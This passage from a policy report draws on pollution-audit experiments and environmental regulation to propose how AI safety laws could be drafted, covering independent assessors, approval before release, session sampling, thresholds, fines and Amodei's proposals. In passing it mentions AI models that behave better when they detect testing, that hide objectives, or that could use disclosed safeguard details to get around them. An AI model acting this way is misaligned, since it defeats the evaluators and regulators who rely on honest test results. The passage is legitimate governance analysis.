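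Across all pollutants, the engineers found 56% of readings within the limit, while the auditors reported about 85%. The auditors had therefore passed roughly two-thirds of the readings that should have failed. Under the new system, the gap shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better firms.

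About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%.

But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limit. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off in over 70% of cases. Below 1.5 times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where a bad result was likely to lead to a serious penalty.

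### How far the result applies elsewhere

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. Around 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year under either system. The fall in pollution was clear only for water, and it depended partly on a few very dirty plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate dropped from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think those readings were real.

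Two years may also be too short to see how people adapt. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, but J-PAL doesn't report how accurate the audits have been since.

Other settings may lack the conditions that made the experiment possible. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of similar plants, while only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier AI model. Duflo and colleagues suggest giving auditors longer assignments when they need time to learn a client's business.

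The engineers could also measure the same chimney again with the same kind of instrument. Auditors of carbon offsets (credits for cutting emissions somewhere else) have to judge what would have happened without the project, which no instrument can measure. Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, write that more than 80% of issued credits might not reflect real reductions. The carbon registry Verra disputes some of the underlying research, and its *Beyond the Headlines* rejects the claim that auditors can't be independent if project developers hire them. The Gujarat results make that claim hard to dismiss, but they don't show that independent auditors would judge offsets accurately.

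Repeating a measurement can expose a dishonest auditor, but it won't correct a misleading test. Plant operators in Gujarat knew when their auditor was coming and could run more cleanly that day, so some of the gap between the auditors' and engineers' readings may not have been the auditors' fault. The engineers avoided this problem by arriving unannounced. If an AI model behaves better when it detects a test, a second assessor who repeats the test will get the same reassuring result.

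### Rule design or enforcement

Cynthia Giles, who ran EPA's enforcement office from 2009 to 2017, argues in *Next Generation Compliance* (2022) that the structure of a rule affects compliance far more than later enforcement does. She writes that for most American environmental rules with available data, at least a quarter of regulated facilities commit serious violations. She recommends writing rules so that complying is easier than not complying.

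Her best example compares two rules for coal-fired power companies. Under the Acid Rain Program, which began in 1995, the companies complied more than 99% of the time. Under New Source Review, which requires modern pollution controls when a company builds or substantially alters a plant, over 70% of the largest companies were in serious violation.

The Acid Rain Program required a company to hold one allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emitted. Instruments measured emissions continuously, and the company sent the data to EPA every quarter. If an instrument broke, the company had to assume emissions that were probably higher than its real ones and buy allowances to match. At the end of the year, EPA compared the company's emissions with its allowances. A company with too few allowances paid an automatic penalty, which was higher than the price of the allowances it should have bought.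 In New York, by contrast, an employer that publishes no bias audit will probably face no consequences.

The comparison is persuasive because it rules out the explanation that some companies are more law-abiding than others. But it doesn't hold everything else constant, and some of the difference in compliance may reflect cost. New Source Review could require expensive new equipment, while Giles notes that rail deregulation had made low-sulphur coal cheaper.

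*Next Generation Compliance and Evidence-Based Policy* (2023), a review of Giles's book in The Regulatory Review, agrees that violations are widespread but calls the evidence for her remedies thin. It points to a large body of research showing that ordinary inspections and fines reduce pollution, both at the plants concerned and at others in the same jurisdiction. It also warns that disclosure can backfire, citing studies of taxpayers that suggest people may comply less when they learn how many others don't. Giles calls enforcement essential but argues that it can't make up for a badly designed rule.

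In another experiment in Gujarat, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), doubling the rate of inspections at randomly chosen plants raised compliance only slightly. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that these plants were more than twice as likely to receive a citation. The extra inspections were therefore a success by the usual measures of an agency's activity, but the regulator found no more extreme polluters.

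The researchers attribute this to poor targeting, although it looks like support for Giles. The regulator already sent its own inspectors to the plants it suspected most, and Duflo and colleagues estimated that those inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would. Assigning auditors at random is therefore useful because it stops plants from choosing lenient ones, but random selection can be a poor way to decide which plants to inspect.

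The Surat market, which the review doesn't mention, is stronger evidence for Giles than her own case studies, because plants randomly assigned to a redesigned rule did better than others in the same city. But the regulator also fined a couple of plants in the first period, which showed the others that it was serious. Automatic penalties, like those in the Acid Rain Program, are both part of a rule's design and a form of enforcement. Giles is probably right that legislators should settle these matters when they write the rule, but the rules she admires work partly because violators reliably lose money.

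### Doubts about the comparison

This report includes the eight cases because each fell short of a stated aim, so they can't show how often mandates fail. They are also weak evidence about why mandates fail. Finding that 90% of failed mandates rely on information from the regulated party would mean little if 90% of successful ones did too. Giles discusses four successes and four failures, which is better, but she chose them knowing how they had turned out. Her figures on violations suggest that shortfalls are common in American environmental law, although breaking a rule is not the same as a rule missing its aim.

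Comparisons within a case are more informative because much else stays the same. Researchers registered their trials but then failed to post the results. Geneticists archived their data when a journal required it, but seldom when the journal only recommended it. Carmakers cut NOx on the road while the CO2 gap persisted. In each comparison, people met the duty that had a check they couldn't easily avoid. These comparisons aren't experiments either, and the duties differ in other ways, such as how much work they involve.

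Most of the studies behind the table lack a control group. Researchers usually compared conditions before and after a rule, while journals, technology and public opinion were also changing. The studies of violence in Congo compared affected areas with others, but they couldn't separate the law's effects from those of the boycott and the mining ban. Only the experiments in Gujarat used random assignment, and they concern industrial pollution in one Indian state.

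Some of the missed aims may have been political gestures. New York's council gave its enforcement agency no new money for the hiring law, and California named no agency to enforce its law on AI training data. Legislators who only wanted credit for acting might write such laws, but so might legislators who were inexperienced or had to compromise. Their response to a known shortfall is better evidence of whether they meant to achieve the aim. The EU added a road test when its NOx limits failed, and the senator who wrote California's AI safety law has called one of its gaps a mistake. However, the European Commission has proposed delaying a correction it had already scheduled for plug-in hybrids.

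Even a gesture can do real harm. Congolese miners lost their income whether or not anyone in Congress expected the law to bring peace.

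## How to write AI safety requirements that reach their aims

A typical AI safety clause might read: "Developers shall test frontier models for severe risks before release and publish the results." A developer could comply by choosing an easy test, publishing a good score and releasing the model the same day. It could also publish a bad score and release the model anyway. The eight cases suggest nine changes that would leave developers fewer ways to comply without reducing the risk. Each change has a drawback, and most of the numbers in the redraft are illustrative.

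### Aims and observations

"Severe risks" covers problems that have little in common. According to Quartz (2026), the federal framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026 distinguishes four: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that accelerates AI development. Publishing the results has a separate aim, to warn people. If a rule leaves one of its aims vague, people may meet only the others, as biomedical researchers did when they included females but didn't compare the sexes. The redraft therefore starts by listing the rule's aims.

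> (1) This law aims to ensure that (a) no developer releases or uses a model that gives people substantial help in building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure, (b) models stay within the limits that their developers and users set, and (c) the government learns of dangerous failures within days.

Legislators who agree about "severe risks" may disagree about which risks to list, so naming the aims can lose votes. A list can also leave out a danger that nobody has thought of. The law could separately require developers to report unlisted risks, but release shouldn't depend on those reports, because nobody could say in advance what would count as passing.

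For each aim, the law then needs the closest thing to it that someone can observe.

| Aim | Before release | After release | What this could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) No help with weapons or attacks | What skilled testers can get from the model, with and without its safeguards | Misuse that got past the safeguards | Attackers with more skill or time than the testers |
| (b) Staying within limits | How often the model exceeds its limits in copies of real tasks | How often it does so in a random sample of real sessions | Failures too rare to appear in the sample |
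| (c) Early warning | Whether the developer's monitoring catches failures that testers plant | Days from each incident to the report | Incidents that nobody notices |

Outsiders can already run something like the planted-failure test. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The number of days from incident to report would help judge how well the law works. It would not be a deadline, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't discovered. The delay would have been about two months for the false police tip.

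> (2) Testers use tasks that resemble real use as closely as possible. The developer states and justifies the assumptions that connect the results to real use. A good result does not count as proof that a model has no hidden objective.

Realistic tests work better for the same reason that road tests worked better than laboratory tests for diesel cars. But they cost more, and their results are harder to compare because two developers will never face exactly the same test. *Declare and Justify* (2024) recommends stating assumptions, such as that the testers were as skilled as a likely attacker.

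Even a realistic test shows only what a model does while someone is testing it, so Seth and Sankarapu want laws to limit the weight given to such evidence.

### Choosing the assessor

> (3) The regulator chooses an independent assessor. The developer gives the assessor the same access to the model, its safeguards and its records as its own safety staff have.

Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more accurately once factories no longer chose or paid them. But giving auditors wide access to an AI model gives more people a chance to leak or steal its weights.

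The most serious practical objection is that there may not be enough assessors. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described testers struggling with models that can detect when they are being watched, while testing still depends on companies volunteering. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. That seems right for now, because a market would offer little choice with so few assessors.

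### Approval and later checks

> (4) The developer may not release the model, or use it to build other models, until the regulator accepts the assessor's report. The report covers every version that the developer submitted. The regulator decides within 30 days and may extend this deadline once, by 30 days, if it gives reasons.

Researchers registered their trials once medical journals made publication depend on it. A requirement for approval works the same way, but only if the regulator has enough staff to do the reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework in which CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, must evaluate each model before release. CAISI can't block a release, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline, so if the agency were short-staffed, models would be released before it finished testing them.

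Under the redraft, an agency's silence should count as neither approval nor refusal. If it counted as refusal, a slow agency could keep any model off the market. The developer would have to wait for a decision but could ask a court to order one. Critics can fairly object that delay also holds back useful models, including safer replacements for ones already in use. An exception for urgent security fixes would reduce that harm.

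> (5) Every three months, the assessor examines a random sample of real sessions, including the developer's internal ones. If the model exceeds its limits more often than the regulator allows, the developer must restrict or withdraw it until it passes a new assessment.

The last sentence is necessary, as Europe's fuel meters show: their readings have no legal effect on carmakers, and the CO2 gap has persisted. The sampling could be expensive, because an assessor would need to check about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000. AI monitors could screen most of these sessions but would miss some failures.

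Customers may also object to strangers reading their conversations. Assessors could begin with developers' internal sessions, where customers' privacy is less of a concern and some of the most dangerous uses take place. Downloadable models are a harder problem, because a developer can't withdraw copies that people already have. Safety rules for these models have to rely almost entirely on the test before release.

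### Who is covered

> (6) A company that spends more than $100 million a year on computation for AI and considers its models exempt must file its reasons and supporting figures. The regulator may check the figures and reject the claim.

New York employers decide for themselves how much their hiring software counts in their decisions, and so whether the city's law covers them. If a company had to claim its exemption in writing, the regulator could check the claim. Writing it would take a lawyer and an engineer a few days. This duty depends on a company's spending, because companies could otherwise claim to be exempt from it too. A company's accounts already record its spending, which is harder to reinterpret than the importance of a software score.

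> (7) The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The regulator reviews these numbers every year and may change them. It may also add a model trained with less computation if tests show it is as capable as the covered ones. The legislature may overturn any change.

The starting numbers come from Anthropic's June framework. SB 53's higher threshold, which only the Legislature can change, left out most of the Claude models released in 2026. A threshold that officials can move makes planning harder for companies near it and lets those officials extend their own powers. The legislature's right to overturn a change is only a partial safeguard, since legislators may not be paying attention.

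### Payment and secrecy

> (8) Covered developers pay a fee proportional to their AI revenue into a fund that pays the assessors. The regulator and the assessor see everything, but only the regulator may redact the public report. The regulator must state what kind of information it has removed and why, and must restore the text when the reason no longer applies.

Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November assessment, so readers had to take some of the evidence on trust. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had admitted in September that the company's own reports have the same weakness, saying "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) reads this as conceding that a report of hundreds of pages may still be incomplete.

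Developers have good reasons for secrecy beyond protecting their research strategy. Charnock and colleagues point out that details of a company's safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. News that a company had shifted much of its computation to internal research might also push competitors to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would keep such details out of the public summaries, though some facts, such as which models belong to the same family, could become public after a short delay.

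This answers the objection about trade secrets fairly well, but a government office holding the secrets of every frontier developer would be a target for spies. The fee would therefore also have to pay for secure premises and carefully vetted staff.

### Reviewing the results

> (9) Three years after the law takes effect, a body independent of the regulator reports on progress towards each aim in paragraph 1 and on the cost of compliance. The regulator must respond within six months by changing its tests and thresholds or explaining why it has not.

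Congress required the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to review the conflict minerals law, so anyone can look up how it turned out. But nobody had to act on what the GAO found. Reviews also need data from before a law takes effect, so someone must start collecting it by then.

The best objection is that catastrophes are rare, so a few years without one provide little evidence of whether a law works. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5% a year without the law and 2.5% with it. The chance of avoiding one for three years would then be 86% without the law and 93% with it, so reviewers who saw three such years could hardly tell whether the law had worked. They would have to rely on more frequent events, such as the failures, misuse and reporting delays in the table of observations, and accept that these are proxies too.

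### How large a fine has to be

Some developers may consider breaking these rules. If a company cares only about money, a fine deters it only when

p × F > G

where p is the chance of detection and punishment, F is the fine and G is the gain from the breach. With a 10% chance and a $1 million fine, the expected cost is $100,000.

Suppose skipping an assessment lets a developer release a model 30 days early, and each day brings in an extra $5 million in profit, for a gain of $150 million. The table is based on one violation and an exchange rate of one dollar per euro.

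| Maximum fine | Expected cost at a 10% chance | Chance needed to outweigh the gain |
|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | $100,000 | Impossible, even if detection is certain |
| New York, $3 million for a later violation | $300,000 | Impossible, even if detection is certain |
| EU, turnover of €10 billion: €300 million | €30 million | More than 50% |
| EU, turnover of €50 billion: €1.5 billion | €150 million | More than 10% |

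The fine would have to exceed $1.5 billion if the chance of detection were 10%, but only $300 million if it were 50%. Better detection can therefore allow a much smaller fine. Even a large fine deters no one if nobody imposes it, as with the American law on trial results.

Everyone can see when a company releases a model to the public without approval, so in this example a fine of slightly more than $5 million a day would remove the profit. Internal use is much harder to detect from outside, so the law depends on embedded assessors and whistleblowers, or on fines so large that even a small chance of paying one deters the company.

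Real companies also worry about their reputation, lawsuits and losing customers, so a smaller fine may be enough for some of them. For others, no fine is large enough. A startup with $50 million in the bank loses $50 million whether the fine is $100 million or $1 billion, and a careless company may break the rules without weighing the consequences. An order to stop using the model avoids both problems because it takes away the gain. The truck engine makers of the 1990s had a strong reason to settle because their assembly lines would have stopped without certificates.

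### Amodei's proposals

Amodei published an outline for American legislation on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that halting or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but that the industry must slow down enough to build the technology safely. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes what each of Amodei's five principles would require.

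| Principle | What it would require | Closest paragraphs of the redraft | What a bill would have to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | 1 and 2 | Which incidents are serious |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models. The government can block release, training or internal use | 3 and 4 | What happens if the tests are late |
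| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outside evaluators "roughly employee-like access" | 3 and 8 | Who chooses and pays them, and who may redact |
| Speed limit | A much more capable model may not help improve later models until a waiting period ends | 4 | How to measure "much more capable" |
| Pacing | The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry | None | What to measure and who sets the pace |

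The proposals go well beyond SB 53, especially on internal use. SB 53 requires summaries of the risks from internal use, while Amodei would let the government stop such use. The principles also support each other, because evaluators inside a company could see whether it was respecting the waiting period.

A government power to block models is weaker than a requirement that developers get approval, though. An overworked agency will let models through by default if it has to act to stop them, but will delay them if developers have to wait for its answer.

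The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Anthropic has already adopted one of 14 days. A developer might avoid a legal waiting period by improving its models in smaller steps. Suppose the period applied only to models that scored at least 10 points above their predecessors on a capability index. A developer could introduce three models in turn, each 4 points better than the last, and gain 12 points without waiting. Lawmakers could prevent this by counting all progress since the last model that was subject to the waiting period.

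A sixty-day period reduces the risk only if someone spends it looking for problems, so the law should specify what the evaluators must finish before it ends.

Anthropic has been less ambitious when drafting rules in more detail. In October, Politico obtained a confidential bill the company had drafted. It would have let the government block a model only if it threatened to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates complained that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

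SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, which is one reason it misses smaller incidents. A high threshold makes more sense for blocking a model than for reporting an incident, because blocking is far more burdensome. But to block a model that had not yet hurt anyone, officials would have to predict that it would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Paragraph 4 of the redraft avoids this problem by making the developer wait until an assessor has found the evidence of safety adequate.

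Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. This seems to leave states more room than Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would have stopped them from regulating the specific safety functions that a federal law covers. Amodei also thinks a company that complies with the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises much of Amodei's broader strategy but strongly agrees with him on both the federal minimum and liability.

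Liability gives a developer a reason to fix a danger that the official tests don't cover. But a company can't lose more than it owns, and a catastrophe could cost far more than that. Amodei and Mowshowitz both conclude that liability isn't enough without regulation.

OpenAI's founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a related proposal the same day. According to VandeHei and Allen, they want shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and they want laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. If that includes proving that a model has no hidden objective, nobody can yet do it. Regulators would then have to either stop all progress at the first threshold or accept weaker evidence as proof.

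### A new agency

Much of the redraft assumes a competent regulator. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that Congress should create one. They compare American technology policy to software that has been patched too many times. The government keeps applying laws written for other industries and purposes, and each patch makes the next one harder. They also point out that AI depends on markets that Congress never properly regulated, including data brokers, cloud computing, search engines and app stores.

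A new expert agency would help most with choosing assessors, updating thresholds and deciding on redactions. New York City assigned enforcement of its hiring law to a department that lacked the expertise and money to do it. Ramzanali and Lenhart's proposal also comes from people who don't sell AI models.

Besides expertise, an agency needs duties it can't quietly neglect, such as the deadlines in paragraph 4 and the outside review in paragraph 9. The EPA understood engines well but still apparently took six years to act on warnings about defeat devices in trucks.

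An agency responsible for the whole technology industry might also neglect frontier safety, because it could count the app store complaints it resolved but not the catastrophes it prevented. It would face the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where measurable work crowds out work that is hard to measure. A separate division with its own budget would reduce that risk. Creating an agency takes years, so Congress would probably have to give CAISI more staff and authority in the meantime.

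### Regulatory capture and small developers

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models, but wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

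Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for a startup that takes in $100 million. A revenue threshold limits the problem. With the $500 million threshold in paragraph 7, a company would pay at most 4% of its revenue, unless the law covered it because of its research spending. Paragraph 8 makes the fee proportional, although each company would still need its own staff to deal with the assessors.

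In October, Sacks said that a bill written by Anthropic had some ideas that could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He is probably right about a threshold based only on computation, because that much computation keeps getting cheaper. But the June framework covers only companies that also have high revenue or research spending. If a law keeps that condition, a startup could train a model above the threshold and remain exempt.

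Even so, exemptions may protect small companies less than lawmakers expect. Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether the $500 million limits in existing proposals spare them the burden. One possible reason is that large customers demand the same paperwork from every supplier, as the biggest buyers did under the conflict minerals law. Whoever conducts the review in paragraph 9 should therefore ask exempt companies what the law has cost them.

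A business that adapts an assessed model to process its own invoices shouldn't have to repeat the whole assessment. It could rely on the original developer's report unless it removes safeguards or adds a lot of training. But as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates worry about small models because people can download them and remove their protections. Any exemption leaves some of that risk in place, and lawmakers should admit this when they set the threshold.

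Some people who favour regulation also distrust Amodei's role in it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports rules for the industry but points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to go public. Limits on the pace of progress could protect its lead. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei mentions that Anthropic has been accused of regulatory capture before because it supported regulation.

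A company's proposal can be good policy even when it serves the company's interests. Cummins had a commercial reason to oppose delaying the NOx limit for trucks, but keeping the deadline also benefited the public through cleaner air. Legislators can judge each provision by asking who would gain from it if the company's stated reasons were false. The waiting period would constrain Anthropic at least as much as most of its competitors. The right to choose its own evaluators or redact their reports would benefit only Anthropic, so someone outside the industry should write the provisions on evaluators and redaction.

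Sacks would instead leave safety to the developers. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown and said, "I think this is becoming a panic." Developers know their models best, but even if most are careful, one careless company could endanger everyone, as Amodei argues. A careful company that delays a release also loses business to its competitors.

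### Rules that go out of date

A detailed safety rule can quickly become useless. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers report their internal models' scores on two tests of programming and research ability, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but warn that the most capable models may be close to the maximum score. If a law named either test, developers might soon have to report scores that no longer distinguished one model from another.

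The redraft therefore puts the aims and duties in the law and leaves the choice of tests to the regulator. Companies can then lobby officials about details that few journalists or voters follow, so the regulator should publish its reasons for every change, along with any advice it received from developers.

Scheduling updates in advance would also help, because they would then happen unless someone stopped them. But the European Commission proposed freezing its scheduled correction for plug-in hybrids the day before the correction was due. Drafters can write rules that make such a decision public and require officials to defend it, but they can't prevent it.
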